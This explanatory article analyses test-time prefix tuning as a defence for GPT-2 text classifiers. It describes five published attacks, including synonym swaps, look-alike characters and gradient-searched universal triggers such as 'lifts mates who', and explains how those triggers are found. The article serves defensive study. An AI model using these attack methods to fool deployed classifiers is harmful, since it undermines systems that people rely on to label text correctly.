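# Test-time prefix tuning as a defence against adversarial inputs

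## Background: adversarial inputs, frozen models and prefixes

Test-time prefix tuning is a defence for text classifiers that run on a large pretrained language model. It aims to keep their answers correct when someone has altered the input to make them wrong. Yang and Liu (2022) introduced the method in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* and gave an example of the problem. Their classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and it correctly labels "it 's just filler ." as negative. Adding the words "lifts mates who" to the front changes the label to positive. Those words don't praise the film, and a person would probably take them for a pasting error and ignore them.

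The altered review is an adversarial input: one that somebody has changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, while its meaning to a person stays much the same. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, write this as a formula. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to label $y$ for text $x$, and suppose that the classifier gets $x$ right. Then $x^* = x + \Delta x$ is adversarial if

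$$\arg\max_y P(y \mid x^*) \neq \arg\max_y P(y \mid x), \qquad \lVert \Delta x \rVert_p < \varepsilon .$$

The bound on the size of the change, $\varepsilon$, suits images, where it limits how far the pixel values move. It is less useful for text, because swapping one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Ren and colleagues therefore also require the new text to be correctly spelled, grammatical and close in meaning to the original. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, instead require a minimum score from a similarity function.

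All of these conditions are proxies for human judgement, and they are sometimes wrong. In the slides for their paper, Yang and Liu illustrate synonym replacement by changing "just" to "hardly" in the same review, after which the classifier labels it positive. But calling a film "hardly filler" is mild praise, so the classifier's new label is arguably correct.

Two measures are common in this field. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly after a stated attack, and the figure means little without the attack's name and strength. The two can differ greatly. For example, Yang and Liu's undefended film-review classifier has a clean accuracy of 92.48% and a robust accuracy of 5.05% against three-word triggers like the one above.

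### Five attacks on text classifiers

Yang and Liu test their defence against five published attacks, which differ in what they change and in how much the attacker has to know about the model.

- PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), from Ren and colleagues, swaps words for synonyms. For each word it looks up the synonyms in a dictionary database and picks the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It then ranks the words by that drop, weighted by how much the word matters to the prediction in the first place, and makes the swaps in order until the label flips. The attacker needs the model's output probabilities and nothing else.
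- VIPER replaces characters with look-alikes, such as a letter with an accent added. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, built it to decide at random, character by character, whether to make a swap, so it needs no knowledge of the model at all.
- SCPN (syntactically controlled paraphrase network) rewrites the whole sentence. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a network to paraphrase a sentence into a chosen grammatical pattern. It turns "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "when the time comes , you 'll be a great thief". This attack, too, works blind.
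- TextBugger, from Li and colleagues, works on both characters and words. It finds the words that matter most and tries five small "bugs" on each: a space inside the word, a missing letter, two letters in the wrong order, a look-alike or neighbouring character, or a word of similar meaning. It keeps whichever bug hurts the classifier's confidence in the right label most. Yang and Liu use a version that ranks words by the model's gradients, meaning the rates at which the output changes as the input changes.
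- Universal triggers are short strings of tokens that cause errors in front of many different inputs. "Lifts mates who" is one.

The last of these needs a little more explanation, because a trigger has much in common with the defence itself. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, look for the string $t_{adv}$ that minimises the average loss for a wrong label $\tilde{y}$ over a whole dataset $\mathcal{T}$:

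$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)) \right].$$

The search starts from a filler string such as "the the the". Each round computes the gradient of the loss over a batch of examples, uses it to estimate which vocabulary items would lower the loss most, and substitutes them into the string. On one film-review classifier, the search ended at "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search takes a lot of computation, but the attacker only has to run it once. After that, anyone can paste the string in front of any input, and triggers found on one model often work on others.

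These attacks vary in how well they preserve meaning. VIPER preserves it well. When Eger and colleagues asked six people to restore altered sentences, they recovered at least 93% of the characters on average, even with four characters in five open to replacement. PWWS changed under 4% of the words in long film reviews, but 25% to 35% in a set of questions sorted by topic. Crowd workers judged that about 18% of SCPN's outputs were not paraphrases. The evidence on TextBugger conflicts. Li and colleagues report that human readers recognised 94.9% of the altered texts correctly, while *ReinforceBug* (2021), which proposes another attack, found that TextBugger altered more than 59% of the words on average and called its success rate an overestimate. Triggers leave the original text intact but look odd, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple heuristics can catch such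 ungrammatical strings. So when robust accuracy is below 100%, a person might also have made some of the model's mistakes.

### How vectors in front of an input change what follows

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 medium, the model in Yang and Liu's experiments, has 24. Every layer computes a new vector at every position, and that vector is the activation of the layer at that position. In the notation of Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, where $h_i$ stacks the activations of all layers at position $i$,

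$$h_i = \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}).$$

Here $z_i$ is the token at position $i$, $\phi$ denotes the model's stored weights, and $h_{<i}$ denotes all activations at earlier positions. Such a model processes tokens from left to right, so whatever comes first can influence everything after it. The top layer's activation at position $i$ gives the probabilities for the next token.

Attention is the operation that carries information between positions. At each position a layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of them vectors. The score $s_{ij} = \exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})$, with $d$ the length of the key vectors, measures how well the query at position $i$ fits the key at position $j$. The output is an average of the values, weighted by these scores:

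$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} s_{ij} v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} s_{ij}} .$$

Now put some extra vectors in front, with keys and values of their own. They join the same average. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) showed that the result splits neatly into two parts:

$$o_i^{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha_i)\, o_i + \alpha_i\, b_i .$$

Here $o_i$ is the old output, $b_i$ is the weighted average of the extra values alone, and $\alpha_i$ is the extra vectors' share of the total score. If the scores of the input tokens add up to 3 and those of the extra vectors add up to 1, then $\alpha_i$ is one quarter, so the layer's new output is three quarters $o_i$ and one quarter $b_i$.

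Within a single layer, then, extra vectors cannot change the relative attention given to different input words. They shrink the original attention output and shift it in some direction. But the next layer computes its queries and keys from the shifted activations, so its relative attention to the input words changes, and the effect builds up from layer to layer. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) confirmed by experiment that a prefix considerably alters attention patterns in deep models.

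The share $\alpha_i$ also depends on the lengths of the prefix and the text. A few prefix vectors before a long document receive only a small part of the total score, while many before a short text can leave little of the score for the text itself. Wang and colleagues argue that this trade-off is the main reason prefixes work poorly on large recent models.

A universal trigger works the same way, since its tokens also come before the text and enter every average. However, the attacker has to choose real tokens from the vocabulary.

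### Prefix-tuning

Prefix-tuning drops that restriction. Li and Liang proposed it as a cheap substitute for fine-tuning, the usual practice of retraining all of a model's weights for each new task and then storing a full copy of the result. They leave the weights $\phi$ alone, which makes the model a frozen model, and reserve a few positions before the input. At those positions the activations come straight from a trainable table $P_\theta$:

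$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i,:] & \text{if } i \text{ is a prefix position} \\ \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The table $P_\theta$ has an entry for every position at every layer. Li and Liang found that training vectors only at the input layer, and letting the model compute the rest, was less expressive. They train $P_\theta$ by backpropagating through the frozen model. Updating the table directly proved unstable, so during training they generate it from a smaller table through an auxiliary network, which they discard afterwards. Their prefixes matched full fine-tuning at describing data tables in words, with 0.1% as many trainable parameters.

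Li and Liang had text generation in mind. Yang and Liu turn classification into a generation task of the smallest possible size. Each input consists of the review, a fixed question ("is this review negative or positive ?") and a marker that announces the answer. The model then predicts one more token, which is the label. The place where it does so, at the marker, is the output position $o$. Training looks for the prefix that makes the correct label $y$ as probable as possible there:

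$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ -\log P(y \mid x; \theta) \right].$$

The result is the base prefix. In Yang and Liu's experiments it occupies ten positions and takes up 1.9 MB, compared with 725 MB for a fine-tuned copy of the model, so one frozen model can serve many tasks with a small prefix file for each.

Tuning only a prefix limits how far a model can adapt. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives the example of a network trained to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. If only two particular coins now occur, no prefix can adapt the network optimally, because the frozen weights still fix how it updates on each flip. Changing the weights gives more freedom. Prefixes also seem to be fragile. In *Exploring Robustness of Prefix Tuning in Noisy Data*, Balakrishnan, Fang and Zhu (2022) corrupted financial texts in several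 ways and found that on most of the corrupted sets, prefix-tuned classifiers lost much of their performance as the noise grew, while full fine-tuning held up better. Wang and colleagues describe how practitioners have moved from prefix-tuning to methods such as LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the frozen weights and beat prefix-tuning on all three classification benchmarks in their comparison.

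### Defences before and during use

Most defences do their work before anyone uses the model. The standard one is adversarial training, which exposes the model to bad inputs while it learns. In the form that Yang and Liu apply to prefixes, it solves a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert r \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(y \mid \mathrm{emb}(x) + r; \theta) \right].$$

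For each training example, an inner loop searches for the small shift $r$ of the word vectors $\mathrm{emb}(x)$ that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the prefix to lower the loss on the shifted example. Yang and Liu run ten inner steps for every outer step, which makes adversarial training much slower than ordinary training. The shifted vectors need not correspond to real words, so the method prepares the classifier for general perturbations rather than a particular attack.

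Data augmentation uses real altered text instead. The developer runs an attack such as PWWS on the training examples and adds the results to the training set. This is slower still, since every altered example requires a search through possible words. (Usage varies: Eger and colleagues call this adversarial training too.)

Other defences change the model's architecture, update its word vectors, or run a separate detector for suspicious inputs. Yang and Liu argue that these methods are poorly suited to prefix-tuning, whose appeal is that the large model stays unchanged and each task adds only a small file.

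Test-time adaptation changes a model's state, prompt or input during inference, using only the unlabelled test data and statistics stored beforehand. Some methods edit the input, some correct the activations directly, and others recompute the normalisation statistics, the means and variances that a layer uses to rescale its activations. Yang and Liu change the prompt by tuning an added prefix for each batch of test inputs and then discarding it. Without labels, every such method needs some other sign that the model has gone wrong, and whether that sign can be trusted depends a good deal on the type of attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered inputs on the undefended model and then tries them on the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the inputs against the whole defended system, including whatever it tunes at inference.

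## How the prefix is tuned for each batch

Yang and Liu use the model's activations to detect an error without knowing the right answer. For example, their classifier labels the two-word review "Remember it ." as positive, but replacing one "m" with a "k" changes the label to negative. The same question and marker follow both versions of the review, so the model receives the same token at the output position. The activations there still differ, because attention has carried over information from the altered word. The defence tunes an added prefix to bring these activations closer to those from correctly classified training examples.

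The developer records and summarises the training activations once, after training the base prefix. The tuning happens again for every batch of test inputs.

### Recording clean activations

The developer first runs the training set through the frozen model, with the base prefix $P_\theta$ in place, and keeps the set $S_C$ of examples that the model classifies correctly. For each layer $j$, the activations at the output position $o$ then form a matrix with one row per example:

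$$H_C^{(j)} = \left[ h_{o,c}^{(j)} \right]_{c \in S_C} \in \mathbb{R}^{|S_C| \times d}.$$

Here $h_{o,c}^{(j)}$ is the activation for example $c$, and $d$ is its length (1,024 in GPT-2 medium). The output position suits this purpose because every input has exactly one, however long the text is, and the token there is always the marker. Other positions would be hard to compare across inputs, since the fifth word of one review is unrelated to the fifth word of another.

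The second step summarises the matrix. Subtracting the mean row from every row gives a centred matrix $\widetilde{H}_C^{(j)}$. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which the centred rows vary most, by means of the singular value decomposition

$$\widetilde{H}_C^{(j)} = U^{(j)} \Sigma^{(j)} {V^{(j)}}^{\mathsf T}.$$

The columns of $V^{(j)}$ are directions at right angles to each other, in order of how much the rows vary along them. The developer keeps the first $p$ columns as $V_p^{(j)}$ and stores

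$$Q^{(j)} = V_p^{(j)} {V_p^{(j)}}^{\mathsf T}.$$

(Yang and Liu write this product with the transpose on the first factor, which gives the same matrix if the singular vectors are the rows of $V_p$ instead of its columns.) Multiplying an activation by $Q^{(j)}$ keeps only the part that lies along the $p$ chosen directions.

Those $p$ directions span the reference subspace of layer $j$, which Yang and Liu call the canonical manifold. A manifold is a shape, such as a curve or a surface, that looks flat up close. This one is flat everywhere, because principal component analysis can only produce lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

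The number $p$ decides how strict the reference is. With $p = d$, the matrix $Q^{(j)}$ changes nothing, every possible activation lies in the subspace, and the defence has nothing to correct. With a very small $p$, ordinary differences between one clean review and another count as errors. For any value in between, the clean training examples themselves usually lie a little way off the subspace. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma^{(j)}$, the mean squared distance of the centred training activations from the subspace is

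$$\frac{1}{|S_C|} \sum_{i > p} \sigma_i^2 .$$

So the activations of clean data normally lie some distance from the subspace. A test activation that lies exactly in the subspace fits it better than the average training example does.

### The matching loss

The third step takes place at inference. It adds a new table of vectors $P'_\psi$ to the base prefix, position by position:

$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i,:] + P'_\psi[i,:] & \text{if } i \text{ is a prefix position} \\ \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

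The base prefix and the model's weights stay fixed, and only $\psi$ changes. For a test batch $S_T$, the output-position activations at layer $j$ form a matrix $H_T^{(j)}$ in the same way as before, and tuning looks for the added prefix that solves

$$\min_\psi \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \left\lVert H_T^{(j)} \left( I - Q^{(j)} \right) \right\rVert_2 .$$

This sum is the matching loss. Multiplying by $I - Q^{(j)}$ leaves only the residual, which is the part of each activation outside the reference subspace. For a single input, each term of the sum is the length of one residual. For a larger batch, the subscript 2 is ambiguous. It could mean the square root of the sum of squared entries or the largest singular value, but in both cases a term is zero only if every row lies in the subspace. Yang and Liu also subtract the batch's mean from the rows when a batch contains more than one input.

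In pseudocode, the whole procedure is as follows.

```
ONCE, after training the base prefix P:
    S_C = training examples that the model classifies correctly with P
    for each layer j = 0, ..., N-1:
        H    = layer-j activations at the output position,
               one row per example in S_C
        H    = H minus its mean row
        V_p  = first p right singular vectors of H, as columns
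        Q[j] = V_p V_p^T

FOR EACH test batch S_T:
    initialise the added prefix P'
    repeat 5 or 10 times:
        run the frozen model on S_T with prefix P + P'
        loss = 0
        for each layer j = 0, ..., N-1:
            H    = layer-j activations at the output position,
                   one row per input in S_T
            if S_T has more than one input: H = H minus its mean row
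            loss = loss + || H (I - Q[j]) ||
        update P' with Adam, using the gradient of loss
    run the frozen model on S_T with prefix P + P' and output the labels
    discard P'
```

Yang and Liu's experiments use GPT-2 medium with ten prefix positions and $N = 3$, so the loss covers only the lowest three of the model's 24 layers. Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, scales each step by running averages of recent gradients. Its first step is about the same size whether the gradient is large or small, so with only five or ten steps, the chosen step size largely determines how far the prefix can move.

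Adam updates the entries of the added prefix directly, without the auxiliary network that stabilised the training of the base prefix. These updates are few and start from a prefix that already works. Yang and Liu write that the same three steps would also suit other kinds of learned prompt, but they tested them only on prefixes.

### How the gradient reaches the prefix

Every operation between the prefix and the loss is differentiable, so backpropagation works through the frozen weights without changing them. For a single input, let $r^{(j)} = h_o^{(j)}(I - Q^{(j)})$ be the residual at layer $j$. As long as the residual is not zero, the derivative of its length is

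$$\frac{\partial \lVert r^{(j)} \rVert}{\partial h_o^{(j)}} = \frac{r^{(j)}}{\lVert r^{(j)} \rVert} .$$

This is a vector of length one that points straight away from the reference subspace. Moving the activation in the opposite direction would shorten the residual fastest. The system can't move the activation directly, though. It can only change the prefix, and the chain rule translates one into the other:

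$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi} = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \frac{r^{(j)}}{\lVert r^{(j)} \rVert} \, \frac{\partial h_o^{(j)}}{\partial \psi} .$$

The last factor comes largely from attention, whose weighted average includes the prefix values. If prefix position $k$ has weight $w_k$ in that average, shifting its value by $\delta$ shifts the average by $w_k \delta$. Changing the prefix keys changes the weights. A change in the prefix also affects the output position indirectly, by altering the activations at the review's words one layer earlier.

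Information passes only upwards through the layers, so a prefix entry at the tenth layer cannot affect an activation at the third, and the entry's gradient is zero. With $N = 3$ and an added prefix that starts at zero, tuning changes the prefix in the lowest three layers at most, and the other 21 keep the base prefix as trained. In the usual implementation, each entry has a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each, so ten positions in three layers come to 61,440 adjustable numbers for each batch.

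Tuning the prefix for a batch requires no labels, unlike training the base prefix, which required a correct label for every example. The matching loss contains only $H_T^{(j)}$, which the model produces for any text, and $Q^{(j)}$, which the developer stored in advance. The developer did use labels earlier to decide which training examples belonged in $S_C$. But $H_C^{(j)}$ stacks the activations of positive and negative reviews in the same matrix without marking their class, so the projection $Q^{(j)}$ describes where correctly classified reviews lie in general, without assigning any part of the subspace to a class.

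### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, that the loss covers a single layer, and that the clean activations all lie along the direction $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. With $p = 1$, the reference subspace is the line through the origin in that direction, and

$$Q = v v^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

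A test input has the activation $(1, 2)$. Multiplying by $Q$ gives $(1.6, 1.2)$, the nearest point on the line. Multiplying by $I - Q$ gives the residual $(-0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1.

A real prefix can't move an activation arbitrarily, so the one in this example shifts only the second coordinate, by an amount $a$. The activation becomes $(1, 2 + a)$ and the residual length becomes $\lvert 1 + 0.8a \rvert$. The residual length is zero at $a = -1.25$, where the activation is $(1, 0.75)$.

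Gradient descent gets close to that point quickly. The squared length $(1 + 0.8a)^2$ has the derivative $1.6(1 + 0.8a)$. Starting from $a = 0$ with a step size of 0.5:

| Steps taken | $a$ | Activation | Residual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| 1 | −0.8 | (1, 1.2) | 0.36 |
| 2 | −1.088 | (1, 0.912) | 0.13 |
| 3 | −1.192 | (1, 0.808) | 0.05 |

Each step multiplies the length by 0.36, so after five steps about 0.006 remains. The formula that Yang and Liu print uses unsquared lengths, whose slope doesn't flatten out near zero. With the same step size, plain gradient descent on that formula would give lengths of 0.68, 0.36 and 0.04, and then overshoot to 0.28.

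Tuning has removed the residual, but the activation has ended up at $(1, 0.75)$ instead of the nearest point on the line, $(1.6, 1.2)$. The loss is zero at both points, but $(1.6, 1.2)$ is at a distance of 2 from the origin and $(1, 0.75)$ is at 1.25. If the layers above answered "positive" for distances over 1.5 and "negative" otherwise, the two points would receive different labels. With 61,440 adjustable numbers instead of one, there are many more ways to reduce the loss. Because the loss is the same everywhere in the subspace, which one the tuning finds depends on the starting point, the optimiser and the number of steps.

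### Typical activations can still be wrong

The activation $(-1, -0.75)$ lies on the same line, on the opposite side of the origin, so its loss is also zero. Suppose that clean positive reviews lie on the upper right half of the line and clean negative reviews on the lower left half. If an attack moves the activation of a positive review to $(-1, -0.75)$, the defence has no residual to remove. The added prefix stays at its initial value, and the review is still labelled negative.

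The matching loss is only a rough measure of how typical an activation is, and typical activations can belong to the wrong class. The loss is zero for any activation in the subspace, including one a hundred times longer than any in the training data, or one that combines the $p$ directions in a way that no real text would produce.

The method can repair an error only if the attack pushed the activation out of the reference subspace and bringing it back allows the later layers to recover the right label. Measuring accuracy under attack tests both conditions together. Research on the geometry of adversarial inputs mainly addresses whether these inputs leave the region where clean data lie.

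### Evidence that altered inputs leave the clean region

Yang and Liu write that altered data often leave the low-dimensional manifold on which clean data lie, citing a theoretical paper, *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018). That paper models each class of data as a separate manifold in a space of many more dimensions. The number of extra dimensions is the codimension. The attacker picks any point on one of the manifolds and moves it by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. If the codimension is high, most of the available directions lead off the manifold. A classifier can then classify every point on the manifolds correctly and still misclassify points very close to them.

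They use the same geometry to argue against relying on adversarial training. Training on small balls around the known examples covers only part of the region that the attacker can reach. They prove that, for a fixed number of examples, this part shrinks towards nothing as the codimension grows. This is a reason to bring inputs back to the data instead of preparing the model for everything around the data, although they do not propose a defence like Yang and Liu's.

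They tested directly where attacks point using artificial data, two circles with the same centre and radii of 1 and 3, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. They trained networks to tell the circles apart and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in a direction computed from the gradient of the loss. Then they measured the angle between each step and the normal space, the set of directions at right angles to the circle. In codimension 1, 88% of the steps lay within 10 degrees of the normal space, compared with 97%, 96% and 93% in codimensions 10, 100 and 500.

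That is good evidence about the circles but weaker evidence about language models, because the experiment concerns inputs rather than activations inside a network and contains no text. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also ran experiments on images of handwritten digits, but there they compared the accuracy of classifiers under attack and did not measure the direction of the changes. The theory also partly assumes that adversarial examples leave the manifold. It defines an adversarial example as a misclassified point in the region around a class manifold, and the analysis concentrates on classifiers that already classify points on the manifold correctly.

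An attack can also leave the data manifold without leaving the reference subspace, because the manifold can be curved while the subspace is flat. If principal component analysis is applied to the two circles, the smallest subspace that contains them is the plane in which they lie. A step from the inner circle straight towards the outer one leaves the manifold at a right angle but stays in the plane, so its matching loss is zero throughout. In codimension 1 the plane is the entire space, and the loss would be zero for every attack in the experiment. With more dimensions, some of the movement can go out of the plane, which would increase the loss, but the reported angles don't distinguish this from movement within the plane.

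Another difference is that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell have a separate, labelled manifold for each class, while Yang and Liu use a single subspace for all classes. With separate manifolds, if $\varepsilon$ is less than half the gap between them, the manifold nearest to an altered point is always the one for its true class, so moving the point there restores its label. A single subspace gives no such guarantee, so the later layers still have to classify the point correctly.

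For text, the most relevant test comes from a different defence. Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, trained a generative network to imitate the embeddings (the vectors that summarise a whole text) of clean texts from three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They then measured how far a new embedding lay from the nearest one the network could produce, or at least the nearest in a random sample of its outputs. The test texts were long film reviews in three versions: the originals, copies with some words replaced by random synonyms, and copies altered by BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to find word replacements that fool the classifier. They matched the share of replaced words in the two altered versions.

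The reviews with random synonyms lay about as far from the clean region as the originals, while the adversarial ones lay clearly further away in all three models. The random synonyms serve as a control, which shows that the attack's choice of words moves an embedding out of the region and that replacing words is not enough. This result supports the idea behind the matching loss better than the circles do, but it covers one kind of attack and uses embeddings from the end of the network. Nguyen and Luu leave the intermediate layers for future work.

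Nguyen and Luu's results also cast doubt on using a single connected region as the reference. Earlier work had found that text embeddings form separate clusters, so Nguyen and Luu built a generator that can produce several disconnected regions. They compared it with a version that produces one connected region, using each to correct embeddings before classification. Accuracy on the film reviews under BERT-Attack was as follows.

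| Model | Separate regions | One connected region |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 33.70% | 4.30% |
| RoBERTa | 51.60% | 2.90% |
| XLNet | 19.20% | 4.00% |

A linear subspace is connected and includes all the empty space between clusters. The comparison doesn't carry over directly, because Nguyen and Luu replace the embedding with one from the generator, whereas the added prefix only nudges activations towards a subspace. But it suggests that a reference can be too permissive to be much use. Nguyen and Luu also found that searching more thoroughly for the closest generated embedding slightly lowered robustness. They hypothesise that the search ends up in low-probability parts of the generator's range that don't correspond to natural text. The matching loss has no term for probability, so it doesn't prevent a similar problem.

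Khoury and Hadfield-Menell mention an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, who trained networks to separate two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions and concluded that adversarial examples occur on the data manifold itself. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) searched the internal space of a generative network for natural-looking inputs that change a classifier's answer. They applied the method to images, machine translation and textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their inputs are natural by the standard of a generator, not of GPT-2's activations, so some might still have a high matching loss, though this isn't guaranteed.

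*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that experiments in the earlier geometric work used synthetic data and small image collections. It also cites Stutz and colleagues, whose work offers a way to reconcile the findings. They showed that ordinary adversarial examples are off the manifold, and argued that those on it are generalisation errors, the mistakes that any imperfect classifier makes on new data. If they are right, the matching loss addresses the errors that are peculiar to attacks and leaves the ordinary ones alone. That is reasonable against an attacker who isn't aware of the defence, but less reassuring if the attacker can search for ordinary errors on purpose. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell did something similar to a classifier that labels each digit by its nearest training examples. They fooled it by moving digits away from neighbours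 of the true class and towards neighbours of other classes, though the altered digits had begun to look like the wrong class to people as well.

### Why the lowest layers

Yang and Liu chose the three lowest layers based on experiments. Tuning the bottom layers gave better robustness than tuning the top ones, and $N = 3$ worked best against universal triggers.

One hypothesis is that errors grow from layer to layer. An altered word changes the lowest activations first, and each layer builds on the changed output of the one below. A correction near the bottom affects every layer after it, so it acts before most of the computation has gone wrong, unlike a correction near the top.

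The lack of labels in the loss suggests another reason. The model computes its answer directly from the top activation at the output position, so clean activations there have to differ systematically between positive and negative reviews. Principal component analysis will probably keep a difference that large among its first $p$ directions. If a successful attack makes the top activation look like that of an ordinary negative review, the activation is close to the reference subspace despite encoding the wrong answer, and the matching loss has little to correct, as at the point $(-1, -0.75)$ in the worked example. In the lowest layers the answer is not yet determined, so making the activations more typical can still let the remaining layers compute the right one. Better results from the bottom layers fit both explanations, so they don't show which is correct.

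*Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2024) provides some independent evidence about where in a network the displacement occurs. It reports, layer by layer, how far adversarial examples fall outside the main directions of the training activations, a quantity similar to the matching loss. In BERT and RoBERTa, which read text in both directions at once, the displacement increased steadily through the network and was largest in the last layers. In LLaMA-2-7b, Vicuna and Mistral-7b, which read from left to right like GPT-2, it was largest in the early layers and smaller in the last ones. The proposed explanation is that layers differ in intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions the data use. Adversarial examples tend to leave the data manifold in layers where this number is far below the length of the activation vector.

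If GPT-2 medium behaves like the other left-to-right models, the displacement that the matching loss can reduce is largest in its lowest layers. The same measurements suggest that the bottom three layers would be a poor choice for BERT. They also make Nguyen and Luu's result weaker evidence about GPT-2, because two of their three models were BERT and RoBERTa, and they took their embeddings from the end of the network, where those two models show the largest displacement.

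## What the text-classification experiments show

Yang and Liu tested the defence on three datasets. SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains short extracts from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. AG's News sorts news stories into four topics. SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) pairs two sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing would score about 50% on SST-2, 25% on AG's News and 33.3% on SNLI.

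For each dataset, they trained a base prefix and measured accuracy on the unaltered test inputs and under each of the five attacks. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage accuracy with the base prefix alone, then with the added prefix.

| Attack | SST-2 (chance 50) | AG's News (chance 25) | SNLI (chance 33.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.48 → 92.59 | 86.42 → 86.50 | 72.48 → 72.74 |
| PWWS | 16.64 → 50.36 | 43.00 → 53.91 | 25.51 → 34.68 |
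| VIPER | 1.92 → 44.65 | 24.55 → 24.93 | 29.69 → 33.64 |
| SCPN | 31.58 → 58.54 | 43.20 → 48.38 | 42.46 → 43.37 |
| TextBugger | 8.84 → 46.68 | 43.22 → 51.79 | 32.88 → 36.59 |
| Universal trigger | 5.05 → 85.72 | 52.20 → 76.47 | 30.20 → 71.03 |

The defence doesn't reduce accuracy on clean text in these experiments. This matters because the system can't detect whether a batch has been altered, so it tunes an added prefix for clean batches too.

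The results against universal triggers are the best in the table. On SNLI, the trigger lowers the undefended classifier's accuracy by 42 points, and the added prefix restores 41 of them. The prefix recovers 92% of the loss on SST-2 and 71% on AG's News. Triggers are probably the easiest of the five attacks to undo, because they leave the original text intact and the classifier only has to ignore a few tokens at the front. Every input in a batch also carries the same trigger, which helps because the whole batch shares one added prefix.

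The other four attacks, which Yang and Liu call in-sentence attacks, change the text itself. On SST-2, the added prefix raises scores by 27 to 43 points, but three of the four final scores are still close to 50% or below it. On SNLI, three of the four final scores are within about three points of 33.3%. SCPN is the exception on both datasets, although on SNLI the prefix raises the score under SCPN by less than one point.

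### What a score near chance means

Suppose that an attacker takes 1,000 reviews and keeps altering each one until the classifier gets it wrong, and that this works for 950 of them. Robust accuracy is 5%. Now someone replaces the classifier with a coin and gives it the same altered reviews. The coin gets about 500 right, so robust accuracy rises to 50%, even though the coin hasn't read anything. (Reversing all of the classifier's answers would do better still, and score 95%.)

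When baseline accuracy is far below chance, a rise to chance is weak evidence that a defence recovers the meaning of the text. The baseline is low because the attacker picked texts that the original classifier gets wrong. Any classifier that makes different mistakes will do better on them.

The SST-2 baselines clearly involve this kind of selection, even for the blind attacks. VIPER's random swaps could reduce a two-class classifier to guessing, but couldn't make it wrong 98% of the time. Someone must have generated several altered versions of a review and kept one that fooled the classifier. The same reasoning applies to SCPN, whose baseline is 31.58%.

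The coin argument fails if the attacker instead searches against the defended system, where a score of 50% would be a real achievement. If a classifier's answers are arbitrary but fixed, each altered version of a review has an even chance of getting the wrong label. An attacker who can try ten versions of each review will then succeed on all but about one review in a thousand, so robust accuracy will be close to zero.

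The evidence suggests that the attacks targeted the undefended model. In their slides, Yang and Liu put the same altered text through both classifiers. The review with "lifts mates who" in front gets the wrong label with the base prefix and the right one with the added prefix. The paper also describes the test batch as already altered when the tuning begins, as it would be in a transfer attack. Neither source rules out a separate search against the defended system for some of the numbers, but the scores look like those of a transfer attack because so many of them are close to chance.

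If the altered texts were the same for both classifiers, we can bound how many errors the defence corrected. The SST-2 test set has 1,821 sentences. Under PWWS, the undefended classifier got 303 right and 1,518 wrong, and the defended one got 917 right. Of those 917, at least 614 and possibly all are sentences that the undefended classifier got wrong. So the defence corrected between about 40% and 60% of the errors, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two labels.

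The sampling error on a score near 50% is about 1.2 points with this many sentences, so 50.36% is indistinguishable from chance. The scores for VIPER and TextBugger are below chance by more than sampling error would explain, which suggests that some altered texts still fool the defended classifier in the way the attacker intended. The SCPN score of 58.54% is clearly above chance.

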